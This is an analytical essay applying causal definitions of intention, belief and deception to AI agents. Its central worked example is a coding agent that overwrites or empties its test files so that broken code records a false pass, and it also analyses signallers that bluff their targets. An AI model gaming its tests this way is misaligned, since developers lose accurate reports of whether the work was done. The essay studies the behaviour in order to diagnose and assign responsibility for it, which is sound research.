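An agent shouldn't count as intending a result it didn't think it could cause. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model.

Actual causation refines the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why the refinement is needed with a case in which Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle. Billy was ready to throw if she didn't, so the bottle would have broken anyway. Actual causation lets us hold some other facts at their actual values when we ask what would have happened without the act. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause.

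A well-known example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the words "in the agent's own model" matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's driving caused a death that he wanted. But in his model the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and the pedestrian's death does not further his goal, so he did not intend it.

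*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* departs from this by assessing intent at the level of design. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. That is the designer's reason, and a trained agent may have chosen its policy for a different reason.

Ward and colleagues also derive the corollary that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome would be the same under every policy. Their example is the sleeping user. The corollary holds whenever the outcome is a minimal set by itself, but it can fail when the agent needs several outcomes together.

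Suppose the only painkiller on sale is a pill that combines a drug with a stomach protectant, and that the drug alone causes an ulcer. To a patient, relief is worth 10 and an ulcer is worth −10, and the pill costs 5. Taking the pill is therefore worth 5, and not taking it is worth 0. She has no ulcer in either case.

Not taking the pill would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 if the drug were in her body anyway, because she would lack the protection. It would also be worth 0 if we guaranteed only that she had no ulcer, but 10 if we guaranteed both outcomes. The two outcomes therefore form a minimal set, so under Definition 6 the patient intentionally causes herself not to have an ulcer, even though she wouldn't have one whatever she did.

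The proof of the causation theorem assumes that an outcome can belong to a minimal set only if the alternative policy would change it, which ignores the effect of guaranteeing the *other* outcomes in the set. The theorem is still true, for the same reason that Suzy's throw counts as a cause. If we keep the drug in the patient's body but take away the pill, she gets an ulcer, so taking the pill is an actual cause of her not getting one. The corollary needs an exception for such cases.

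### Reading possible intentions from the graph

Finding minimal sets takes a lot of calculation, but the causal graph alone can rule out some intentions. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from the decision, through the outcome's variable, to the agent's utility. This result is called *soundness*. In Bob's case, a path runs from the fire through the insurance payment to his utility. The path to Alice's car stops there because Bob doesn't care about the car, so he cannot intend its destruction in any model with that graph.

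*Completeness* is the converse result that, whenever a graph contains such a path, an agent would intend the outcome under some choice of equations and probabilities. To prove it, Ward and colleagues construct a model in which each variable on the path passes on a high or low value, and the agent's utility depends entirely on which value arrives. Any stricter test based on the graph alone would therefore wrongly rule out some cases of intention. However, a path shows only that intention is possible, not that a particular agent has it.

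The same path marks what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one, we keep the agent's optimal decision but let a single variable respond as though the agent had decided something else. There is an incentive on that variable if, for every optimal policy, some such change would alter the agent's expected utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper, explains why both halves of the path are needed. The agent cannot influence the variable unless a path leads to it from the decision, and cannot gain by changing it unless a path leads from it to utility.

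Ward and colleagues take the shared criterion to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. But the two notions do not always pick out the same variables. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and he would pay 5 to spare Alice's car. The fire is then worth 100 − 20 − 5 = 75. If the car responded as though he had not started the fire, he would get 80, so there is an incentive on the car. But if the car were certain to be destroyed, leaving the garage alone would be worth −5, and he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend the car's destruction. An incentive shows that a variable matters to the agent, even if the agent's act changes it for the worse, whereas intention requires the outcome to be part of the reason for the act.

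### Where minimality still gives odd results

The student who studies to get good grades and a job was a problem for the 2018 definition, which implied that she did not intend to get the job. Definition 6 gives the same result. Her example has no uncertainty, so there is only one setting, and a contextual intervention has the same effect as an ordinary one.

This happens because she also values grades for their own sake. Suppose the grades are worth *g* instead of 10, while the job is still worth 10 and the effort of studying still subtracts 1. Studying is then worth *g* + 9, and not studying with the job guaranteed is worth 10. She intends to get the job only if *g* is at most 1. If she doesn't care about grades for their own sake, she intends to get both the grades and the job. If she values grades enough to study for them alone, she no longer intends to get the job, although she wants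 it as much as before.

Her case also shows that an outcome can lie on a path from a decision to utility without being intended. The graph has a path from studying through the job to her utility, and the job has an instrumental control incentive, since losing only the job would cut her utility from 19 to 9. Under Definition 6, she still doesn't intend to get the job.

Minimality over settings can cause a similar problem. In the version where Bob doesn't care about Alice's car, the fire is worth 100 − 20 = 80. Suppose one of two clerks will handle his claim, the usual clerk with probability 0.95 or a substitute with probability 0.05, and both would pay. If we guarantee the payment only when the usual clerk handles the claim, leaving the garage alone is worth 95, which is better than the fire. The guarantee doesn't need to cover the substitute's setting, so under this definition, if the substitute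 handles the claim, Bob did not intend to collect the money.

That conclusion is wrong. An analyst can avoid it by leaving the clerks out of the model, since Bob doesn't care who pays him. But as with the student's sense of accomplishment in the 2018 paper, the analyst must first notice the error. The error arises because the act has a downside. If most of the benefit is guaranteed, the rest may not be enough to justify the act, and the definition then doesn't count the rest as intended.

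### Ashton's requirements

Ashton wanted definitions of intent that courts could apply to algorithms, and drew up a list of requirements for them from criminal law. The 2021 version of Ashton's paper lists twelve requirements. Ward and colleagues compare their definition with seven of them, which come first in this table.

| Requirement | Does Definition 6 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its act can cause the result | Yes |
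| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Mostly |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what was foreseeable | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes, if we consider every setting |
| Means are intended along with ends | Yes, in the standard examples |
| Nearly certain side effects can be obliquely intended | No |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to future acts | Yes, by treating the policy as fixed |
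| The agent is aware, or could be aware, of the result | Yes, since its model includes the result |
| The agent could have acted otherwise | Yes, since the reference set needs an alternative |
| The agent has actually acted | Not required |
| The act causes the result | Yes, in the agent's model |
| We judge the intent the agent had when it acted | Yes, if we use its model from that time |

Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets six of their seven criteria, and they accept that it does not cover side effects. Two of the six claims need some qualification.

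Lawyers care how a definition of intention treats unlikely outcomes, because if intention required a likely outcome, people could attempt long shots with impunity. Ashton's example is the "Cowardly Jackal", an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. Suppose he has a 1% chance of hitting, values the target's death at 1,000 and loses 1 by shooting. Shooting then has an expected value of 9. If we guarantee the death in the setting where the shot would hit, not shooting has an expected value of 10, so he intends the death there despite the low odds. But the example of the two clerks shows that an agent may not count as intending an outcome in an unlikely setting when the likelier ones already give enough reason to act.

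Success matters because Definition 6 covers only the outcome that actually occurs in a setting. If the assassin misses, the target lives, so the assassin has not intentionally caused a death in that setting. To find him guilty of an attempt, we have to check whether he would have intentionally caused a death in any of the other settings in his model. This also works when success was impossible. Ashton discusses a bomber who unknowingly bought fake explosives from undercover police, and whom English law can still convict of an attempt. The bomber's model includes a setting where the bomb explodes, although it could not have exploded in reality.

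The requirement that the agent has acted is harder to reconcile with Definition 6. Ashton thinks that someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket doesn't intend to win until they buy it. Definition 6 applies as soon as an agent has a policy, even if the agent hasn't acted on it yet. This may help a developer who wants to examine a system before deployment, but it is a weaker standard than a court would use for an attempt.

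Ashton's own definition of direct intent is broader in another way. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that the act could cause it. The agent must also have aimed at the result, but this condition is met if some alternative was less likely to cause it. Bob could have left his garage alone, which was less likely to destroy Alice's car, so by this standard he directly intended to destroy it. Ward and colleagues don't count destroying the car as intended, because their definition depends on Bob's reason for acting, and the difference in probability shows only that he had an alternative.

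### A single decision and direct intent

Definition 6 treats the choice of a policy as the agent's only decision, and Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions for later work. We can therefore ask only why the agent chose this whole policy over another, not why it took the tenth step. We also cannot represent an agent that starts with one aim and adopts another halfway through.

The definition also covers only *direct* intent, where the outcome is a reason for acting. If a man bombs a plane to collect the insurance, Definition 6 does not count the passengers' deaths as intended, even if he is certain they will die. The law often holds people responsible for such foreseen side effects under a separate category, oblique intent.

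## What an agent that games its tests intends

The coding agent makes one decision in a model with two settings, so we can apply Definition 6 to it by hand. The calculations below are a new application of the definition to an example that Ward and colleagues do not discuss.

The agent values only the recorded pass (U = 10R). Overwriting the tests is worth 10, honest work 5 and doing nothing 0. We check whether the agent intends the pass by guaranteeing R = 1 in some settings and seeing whether an alternative to overwriting the tests becomes worth at least 10.

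| Settings with a guaranteed pass | Value of honest work | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Solvable | 5 | 5 |
| Not solvable | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Guaranteeing a pass on a solvable problem adds nothing to honest work, which would have passed anyway. Guaranteeing a pass on an unsolvable problem raises the expected reward of honest work to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as overwriting. The agent therefore intends the pass only on the unsolvable problem when the alternative is honest work. When the alternative is doing nothing, it intends the pass on both problems, because doing nothing reaches 10 only if we guarantee both passes.

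Including both alternatives in the reference set gives the same result as including only honest work. This is because Definition 6 requires only one alternative to match the agent's policy, and honest work does so with the smaller guarantee.

### Which comparison fits a charge of cheating

Someone who accuses the agent of cheating objects that it overwrote the tests instead of doing the work, so the natural comparison is with honest work. That comparison shows that cheating gained the agent a pass on problems it couldn't solve. Doing nothing is the right comparison for explaining why the agent acted at all.

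Suppose the agent overwrites the tests and an engineer later finds that it could have solved the problem. Compared with honest work, the agent did not intend the pass in that run. This result may seem too lenient, because the agent couldn't tell whether the problem was solvable and chose one policy for both cases. If we are judging the policy, we should ask whether the agent intends the pass in *any* setting it considers possible, as we did for the assassin who misses. By that standard, it intends the pass whichever kind of problem it got.

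If an agent is certain it can solve the problem, honest work is also worth 10. The two options then tie before we guarantee anything, so the agent intends nothing relative to honest work. An agent that cares only about passing has no reason to cheat in this case. One that cheats anyway must be gaining something else, most likely less work.

### Adding the cost of effort

Let C measure the agent's effort, which is 2 for honest work, 1 for overwriting and 0 for doing nothing. Utility becomes U = 10R − C. Honest work now has a utility of 5 − 2 = 3, overwriting 10 − 1 = 9, and doing nothing 0.

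| Held at the values overwriting would give | Value of honest work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Cost of 1 in both settings | 4 |
| Pass where not solvable | 8 |
| Pass where not solvable, cost of 1 in one setting | 8.5 |
| Pass where not solvable, cost of 1 in both settings | 9 |

Only the last row reaches 9, so compared with honest work, the agent intends both the pass on unsolvable problems and the saved effort. If the agent were certain of solving the problem, honest work would be worth 8. Guaranteeing the saved effort alone would then raise the value to 9, which means the agent would be cheating only to save effort.

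Overwriting doesn't save effort if we compare it with doing nothing, which takes less effort. Similarly, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper, the man's new shoes counted as a reason only against an alternative that would have ruined them.

The costs also give a second reason to compare cheating with honest work rather than with doing nothing. Suppose that 95% of problems are solvable. If a pass were guaranteed on only those problems, doing nothing would be worth 9.5, more than the 9 that cheating is worth. The comparison with doing nothing then implies that the agent doesn't intend to pass the remaining 5%, the problems it could pass only by cheating. The same error arose with Bob's two insurance clerks.

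Using honest work as the comparison avoids this problem. If we fix both the pass and the cost at the values overwriting would give, honest work is worth exactly as much as overwriting, because nothing else affects utility. Both parts of this guarantee add something, so we cannot drop either. This holds as long as overwriting has no disadvantage compared with honest work.

A punishment for tampering is such a disadvantage. With an expected penalty of 3, overwriting is worth 6. Honest work with a guaranteed pass on unsolvable problems is worth 8, so the pass alone is now enough, and the saved effort drops out of the minimal set. A developer who took the definition at face value would conclude that the penalty had removed one of the agent's motives, though the agent dislikes effort as much as before.

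### The overwritten file and the broken code

We can test the overwritten file (M = 1) in the same way. In the version without costs, suppose the file gets overwritten on unsolvable problems even when the agent works honestly. The agent then passes, so honest work is worth 10, and the agent intends M = 1 on those problems. With costs, guaranteeing the overwritten file raises the value of honest work only to 8, and we have to add the lower cost to reach 9, as we did for the pass. If we compare with doing nothing instead of honest work, the agent intends M = 1 in both settings. Either way, it intends the overwriting as a means, even though it attaches no value to the contents of the test file.

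Under this definition, the agent does not intend the broken code (T = 0), because guaranteeing it never makes an alternative more attractive. If we guarantee broken code on solvable problems, honest work loses its passes there and falls from 5 to 0. On unsolvable problems the code would be broken anyway, so the guarantee changes nothing. It also makes no difference to the alternative of doing nothing. Broken code cannot be part of a larger minimal set either, since any guarantee that includes it would work at least as well without it.

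So the agent does not intend to leave the code broken. The equations rule this intention out, but the causal graph alone could not, because it has a path from the decision through T to the agent's utility.

### What separates a cheat from an honest worker

A second agent has the same utility, U = 10R, but its test file is locked. Honest work is worth 5 and its other two options are worth 0, so it works honestly. If a pass were guaranteed on solvable problems, doing nothing would also be worth 5, so this agent intends the pass too.

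Intending the reward therefore does not make an agent a cheat. Both agents want only the recorded pass and act to get it, but they differ in the means they intend. The first intends M = 1 and is indifferent to T. The second intends T = 1, because if *working code* were guaranteed on solvable problems, doing nothing would serve it as well as honest work.

An agent that values only working code, with U = 10T, works honestly whether or not the file is locked, because overwriting is worth 0 to it. Its graph has no path from R to utility, so by Ward and colleagues' soundness theorem it cannot intend the recorded pass, whatever the probabilities. Calculating the utilities gives the same result, because doing nothing is still worth 0 when a pass is guaranteed.

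Most real agents probably care about some mixture of passing the tests and writing working code. If working code adds 4 to the value of a pass (U = 10R + 4T), honest work is worth 0.5 × 14 = 7 and overwriting is still worth 10, so the agent overwrites. Guaranteeing a pass on unsolvable problems would raise the value of honest work to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, and the agent would no longer overwrite. It therefore intends the pass on those problems, and it intends the overwritten file for the same reason. It would have preferred working code, but not strongly enough to change what it does.

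If working code adds 12 instead, honest work is worth 0.5 × 22 = 11 and the agent does the job properly. When the alternative is overwriting, its reason for honest work is the working code, because guaranteeing working code on solvable problems would make overwriting worth 16. When the alternative is doing nothing, the definition gives the same wrong result as it did for the student who wanted both grades and a job. Guaranteeing working code on those problems also guarantees the pass and makes doing nothing worth 11, whereas guaranteeing only the pass makes it worth 5. The pass is therefore never part of a minimal set, so under the definition the agent does not intend to pass, even though it values passing at 10.

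| Utility | Test file | What the agent does | Compared with | Means or end it intends | Does it intend the pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | Unlocked | Overwrites | Honest work | Overwritten file | Yes |
| 10R | Locked | Works honestly | Doing nothing | Working code | Yes |
| 10T | Either | Works honestly | Doing nothing | Working code | No |
| 10R + 4T | Unlocked | Overwrites | Honest work | Overwritten file | Yes |
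| 10R + 12T | Unlocked | Works honestly | Doing nothing | Working code | No, although it values one |

The last column doesn't sort the cheats from the honest workers, and the column before it does.

M is specific to this exploit. An agent that hard-codes the expected answers leaves the test file alone, so its model would need a different variable. In each exploit, the agent intends something on a route to passing the tests that bypasses working code. This doesn't prove that the agent is cheating, because a developer might have asked it to replace obsolete tests, or it might wrongly think that somebody had. Whether a route is legitimate depends on the rules of the task, which the utility function and the causal graph don't contain.

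### Foreseen but not intended

The agent did not intend to leave the code broken, even though the broken code is what its developer will complain about. But it may still intend this *obliquely*, as a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths.

In England and Wales, as Ashton explains, juries in such murder cases are directed under *R v Woollin* that they may find the necessary intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant appreciated this. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adopted at least in part, separates acting *purposely*, where the result is the person's "conscious object", from acting *knowingly*, where the person is aware that the result is practically certain.

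Ashton turns this into a formal condition. Suppose an agent directly intends some outcome. It obliquely intends a separate side effect if, by its own probabilities, the side effect is more likely than some high threshold in either of two situations:

- the agent performs the action;
- the agent performs the action *and* the intended outcome occurs.

Ashton adds this condition to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of direct intent, but we can add it to Definition 6 just as well. The coding agent directly intends the tests to pass. If it overwrites them, the probability of broken code is 1, so it obliquely intends the broken code at any threshold.

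An honest agent does not intend broken code, even when it will almost certainly fail. Suppose that only 2% of problems are solvable, the file is locked and the agent loses nothing by trying. The probability of broken code is then 98%, which would exceed a threshold of 95%. But the agent directly intends working code, and Ashton's condition excludes the opposite of anything the agent directly intends. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued for a similar exception, which Ashton illustrates with a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child, to save the child from something worse.

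The broken code is a difficult case, though, because Ashton's less formal definition, which follows the law more closely, requires the action to *cause* the side effect. Overwriting the tests causes the code to be broken only if honest work would have fixed it, which has a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, the code would have been broken whatever the agent did. The agent is therefore certain that the code will be broken, but not that it will have caused this. Compared with doing nothing, overwriting never causes the code to be broken.

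The difficulty goes away if we describe the harm as a false pass. Let F = 1 if the system records a pass for code that doesn't work (R = 1 and T = 0). Overwriting gives F = 1 in both settings, while honest work and doing nothing always give F = 0. Overwriting therefore causes a false pass for certain, whichever alternative we compare it with. Nothing the agent values depends on F, so the agent cannot directly intend the false pass, but it obliquely intends it on either of Ashton's definitions. This description also fits the complaint better, because an agent that does nothing leaves the code broken too, and nobody would call that cheating.

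The second situation in Ashton's condition covers exploits that seldom work. Ashton's example is a bomb with a 1.5% chance of going off. If it goes off, the passengers are certain to die, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths even though they are unlikely. Similarly, suppose the coding agent cannot solve the problem and file permissions will block the overwriting 98.5% of the time. A false pass is unlikely, but any pass the system records is certain to be false.

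Ashton's definition of oblique intent also covers many side effects that nobody cares about, so someone has to decide separately which ones matter. Under this definition, the man who bombs his plane obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton concedes is slightly strange. A coding agent likewise obliquely intends every log entry that it knows its commands will produce.

### Whether the charge needs direct intent

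We can call reward exploitation *deliberate* if the agent intends the score, intends the illegitimate means and does not believe the task is done. Should "intends" mean direct intent, or is it enough that the agent foresaw the score and the overwriting as practically certain?

Ashton gives several reasons for taking oblique intent seriously in algorithms. An algorithm is more likely to do harm as a side effect of pursuing something else than by aiming at the harm. If only direct intent counted, anyone could escape a charge by naming a different purpose. Oblique intent should also be easier to establish, because we don't need to know the agent's utility function, or even which outcome it was aiming at, as long as it was aiming at some other outcome. For a neural network whose utility function nobody wrote down, this is a considerable advantage. (We do still need to know what the agent thought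 would happen, which may be no easier to find out.)

Another agent might only want to free some disk space. It runs a clean-up command that it knows will also replace the test file with an empty one that always passes. Freeing the space is worth 5 to this agent and passing the test is worth nothing, so running the command is worth 5 and honest work is worth 0. If the overwritten file or the pass were guaranteed whatever the agent did, honest work would still be worth 0. If the free space were guaranteed, honest work would be worth 5, the same as running the command. The agent therefore directly intends only the disk space. If foreseeing an outcome were enough to intend it, this agent would count as exploiting the test deliberately, just like the agent that wanted the pass.

 

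These agents should be judged differently, because locking the test file would be enough to stop the one that wants disk space, but not the one that wants the pass. The disk-space agent is careless about its developer's interests, which is a different fault from deliberately gaming the test.

Private law sometimes makes the same distinction. Ashton cites the view that certain economic wrongs require a purpose to harm, because ordinary competition would otherwise become unlawful. A shop that cuts its prices, for example, may know that its rival will lose money. Similarly, an agent that submits a large program can be practically certain that some bug remains, but it is not cheating by submitting it.

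Loosening the definition of direct intent doesn't help. Under Ashton's broader definition, the coding agent would directly intend the broken code, because honest work is less likely to leave the code broken. But the disk-space agent would also directly intend the false pass, because honest work never produces one, so we again couldn't tell the two agents apart.

Requiring direct intent for every charge would be too lenient. No agent with U = 10R directly intends the false pass, so every agent that cheats only for the reward would be acquitted.

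The sensible standard requires that the agent directly intend the score and the means of getting it, but only know that the task is undone. This mix has a precedent in criminal law. The Model Penal Code defines purpose and knowledge "with respect to a material element of an offense", so a single crime can require purpose for one element and only knowledge for another.

### What merging variables hides

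All of these verdicts depend on keeping T, M and R separate, which a modeller might easily fail to do. Many evaluations report a problem as "solved" when its tests pass, which merges T and R into a single success variable. The agent then counts as successful whether it works honestly on a solvable problem or overwrites the tests.

In this merged model, the cheating agent intends to succeed, and overwriting the file is one way to do it. The model cannot describe a false pass because it doesn't distinguish passing the tests from having working code. It also treats the agents with U = 10R and U = 10T as the same agent, which assigns a utility of 10 to success. Overwriting then appears to be worth 10 to both, although it is worth 0 to the one that values working code. The model therefore wrongly predicts that this agent will cheat, so it misrepresents the agent's behaviour as well as its intentions.

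Merging M with R does less damage. Suppose the modeller keeps T but treats overwriting the file and getting a recorded pass as one event, so that the decision to overwrite leads straight to R = 1. With honest work as the alternative, the agent still intends the pass on unsolvable problems and still doesn't intend the broken code. But the model no longer has a variable for the means, so it can't express the charge that the agent intended to tamper with the tests. It can express only an intention to pass, which the honest agent has too. We also can't represent an engineer who locks the file, because the nearest equivalent to M = 0 is now R = 0, which makes honest work worthless as well.

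A third merger makes the agent look worse. Suppose the modeller replaces M with a single event, "the agent gets broken code past the tests by replacing them", which causes the pass. If this event is guaranteed on unsolvable problems, honest work is worth 10, so the agent now *directly* intends to get broken code past the tests. With separate variables, it only foresaw that the code would be broken. The same thing happened in the loop trolley problem when we merged the hit with the man's death.

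The coarser model suited the agent in the earlier example, who could not imagine one event without the other. A coding agent probably can imagine replacing a test file without leaving the code broken. If it can edit both files, it could fix the code and replace the tests in the same run.

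## Belief and deception: when the exploiter knows and misleads

A coding agent can also replace a test file because it believes that the code already works, that the failing tests are out of date, and that the developer asked it to replace them. Suppose its utility is 10 if a pass is recorded (R = 1) and the code works (T = 1), and 0 otherwise. In its own model, leaving the file alone is worth 0, because the old tests would keep failing, and replacing it is worth 10. If the file were guaranteed to be overwritten anyway, leaving it alone would also be worth 10, so the agent intends the overwrite (M = 1). By the same reasoning, it intends the pass.

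The cheating agent has the same two intentions as the other agent. If the other agent is wrong about the tests, their logs will also match. Judging by intention alone would therefore classify an agent that was trying to follow instructions as cheating.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, a driver named Louis runs over his uncle without recognising him, and an observer could misjudge Louis in a similar way. But Louis's false belief means that he doesn't intend the death, whereas the agent still intends to overwrite the file and is mistaken only about what overwriting it will amount to. We therefore have to ask about the agent's beliefs separately from its intentions.

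### A test for deliberate exploitation

Under the three-part test, an agent exploits its reward deliberately if it intends the score, intends the illegitimate means and does not believe that the task is done. This test is a new proposal based on definitions from the papers on causal intention.

| Why the agent acts | Intends the pass? | Intends the overwritten file? | Believes the code works? | Deliberate exploitation? |
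|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the pass and cheats to get it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thinks the tests are out of date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants the pass, but the file is locked, so it works honestly | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Wants disk space and runs a clean-up command | No | No | No | No |
| Wants a shorter test run and replaces slow tests | No | Yes | No | No |

The agent that replaces slow tests shows why we should ask whether an agent intended to raise its score, as well as whether it intended to tamper with the tests. This agent has tampered with the tests, and its developer should stop it, but it would replace them even if they had no effect on its score.

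"Does not believe that the task is done" is a weaker condition than "believes that the task is not done". An agent might finish an honest attempt, have no idea whether the code works, and replace the tests to be safe. Under the weaker condition, this counts as deliberate exploitation, which seems right because the agent secured a pass without any belief about whether its code worked.

### What counts as believing

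The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case. That is hard to check in a neural network, and asking the network may not help. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two language models to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. But every run had been in exactly the same state before the question, so the models had no earlier choice to report. When the prompt named the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability. A model's later account of what it believed could be invented in the same way as the reports of a secret choice.

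In their 2023 paper on deception, Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour instead. An agent believes a proposition if:

- it acts as though it knew the proposition were true;
- it would have acted differently had it known the proposition were false.

To check whether an agent believes a proposition, we add an information link to the causal game so that the agent observes whether the proposition is true before it decides. We then compare what it would do in each case with what it actually does. Philosophers often use the term *acceptance* for acting as though a proposition were certain, and distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues equate the two because they think acceptance is the relevant notion for agents that have reasons to influence each other's behaviour.

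The proposition has to be settled before the agent decides. Whether the *submitted* code works depends on the agent's decision, so a link from that fact to the decision would create a loop, which these models don't allow. But we can ask whether the agent, when it turns to the test file, believes the *current* code works.

The agent that thinks the tests are out of date believes that the code works. It replaces the tests, as it would if it knew the code worked. If it learned that the code was broken, it would repair the code instead, because replacing the tests would be worth nothing to it. The cheating agent, with U = 10R, replaces the tests whether or not the code works, so it does not have this belief.

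A third agent combines the two cases. It sincerely thinks that the code works and the tests are out of date, but it values only the recorded pass. It would have replaced the tests even if it had known that the code was broken. Under the functional definition, it therefore doesn't believe that the code works, so the three-part test classifies it as deceptive.

That verdict is harsh as a judgement of what the agent did on this occasion. A man who takes an umbrella he thinks is his own has not stolen it, even if he would happily have done so. But the verdict is useful to a developer choosing a fix. Telling this agent that the tests are correct would not stop it from replacing them, because its view of the code made no difference to what it did, so it needs the same treatment as the cheat. The functional definition therefore suits diagnosis better than blame, which requires evidence of belief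 in the ordinary sense.

### Should the agent know that its developer would object?

Suppose a developer writes "get the tests passing before the demo", and an agent that knows the code is broken takes this as permission to replace the tests. If the developer did intend to allow that, replacing the tests is legitimate and the agent isn't exploiting anything. If she didn't, the agent meets all three conditions even though it thought it was doing as she asked.

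Adding a fourth condition, that the agent knows its developer would object, would wrongly exclude some agents from the definition of deliberate exploitation. An agent with U = 10R overwrites the file whether or not anyone objects, so by the functional definition it does not believe that the developer objects. In general, the less an agent's behaviour depends on its developer's wishes, the less likely it is to meet this condition.

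Permission works better as a defence. The agent is excused if it believes it has permission, which under the functional definition means that it would have left the tests alone if it had known it lacked permission. This defence covers the agent that misread the developer's message but not the indifferent agent.

The defence is hard to test on a language model, because a prompt can change what the model believes or merely get it to play along. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, so they concluded that the prompt had probably changed its beliefs about itself. When they used less plausible scenarios from an honesty benchmark, Gemini almost always dropped the role once told it could stop role-playing. An experimenter who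 tells a model "the developer is happy for you to edit the tests" could likewise change its beliefs or only get it to play along.

### Deception in a war game

Whether the agent misleads anyone is a further question. Ward and colleagues start from a philosophical definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Ward (2022), in *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, gave an early version of the formal account. In the 2023 version, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

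1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

The main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 units if it isn't attacked and, separately, 1 unit for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 unit for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

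In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The signaller could instead be honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak.

| Signaller's policy | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest signalling | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest signalling, with "no attack" guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

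If the target is guaranteed not to attack, honest signalling becomes the better policy, so the signaller's reason for always defending is to prevent an attack. We can use Definition 6 from the 2024 paper to find the cases in which the signaller intends this. Guaranteeing no attack only when the signaller is weak already raises the payoff from honest signalling to 3.0, and extending the guarantee to when the signaller is strong adds nothing. With honest signalling as the alternative policy, the signaller therefore intends the target to hold back only when the signaller is weak and bluffing.

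The target never attacks, which is what it would do if it knew the signaller was strong. If it knew the signaller was weak, it would attack. It therefore believes the signaller is strong, which is false one time in ten. The signaller defends whatever its type, so by the functional definition it does not believe that it is strong. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions for deception hold, so the signaller deceives the target.

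Oddly, this means a strong signaller doesn't believe it is strong either, although it can see that it is. This doesn't change the verdicts on deception, because nobody can deceive anyone about a true proposition. But "does not believe" here covers cases ranging from knowing that something is false to knowing that it is true and not acting on it.

The functional definition also treats belief as all or nothing. The target gives the signaller a 90% chance of being strong, and counts as fully believing that the signaller is strong. With these payoffs, it would hold back at any probability above 50%. Suppose attacking a weak signaller were worth 20 units to the target instead. If the signaller always defended, attacking every time would be worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, while never attacking would be worth 0.9. The target would therefore attack every time, and would count as believing that the signaller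 was weak even though it gave this only a 10% chance. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that using degrees of belief might give a more precise measure of deception.

### The submarine and the umpire

The intention condition excludes accidental misleading, as when noise garbles a submarine's honest message. Suppose that noise reverses one message in ten, that the other submarine steers by whatever message it receives, and that the signaller gets 10 units if the other submarine avoids the mines. An honest message is then worth 9 units on average, and a false one is worth 1. If we guarantee the course that honesty would produce wherever the message arrives intact, sending false messages is worth 10, more than honesty, because the reversed ones also steer the other submarine to safety. Adding the reversed messages to the guarantee would only send the submarine into the mines, so they are never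 part of a minimal set.

The signaller therefore does not intend the fatal course. The other two conditions hold, because the submarine in danger has a false belief about where the mines are, and the signaller doesn't share it. If the definition had no intention condition, the signaller would count as a deceiver.

The umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call meets the intention condition, since he wants the player to act on his call, and the player ends up with a false belief. But the umpire would have called the ball out if he had known it was out, so he believes his own call. That belief is the only reason he does not count as deceiving the player. Likewise, a coding agent does not deceive if it runs its own faulty check and then reports in good faith that the code works.

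Suppose, though, that one player has bribed the umpire to call every ball in. The umpire sees a ball as in, calls it in, and is wrong. He would have made the same call whatever he saw, so under the functional definition he doesn't believe the ball was in, and he deceives the other player. Most people would say that he had agreed to deceive but made an honest mistake on this call. The agent that sincerely thought the tests were out of date, but would have replaced them anyway, raised the same problem.

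The condition on the target's belief also has a gap. Ward and colleagues explain it as meaning that the target is *caused* to have a false belief, but the condition as stated requires only that the target has one. For example, a car dealer might truthfully mention a car's low mileage to win over a buyer who has misread an advertisement and thinks the car has four-wheel drive, which she insists on. The dealer knows that it doesn't, and keeps quiet. He intends the sale, she is acting on a false belief, and he doesn't share that belief, so he meets all three conditions without having caused her mistake. People would disagree about whether this is deception. A survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) includes among its questions whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs, as opposed to preventing true ones.

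### Adding a reviewer to the coding example

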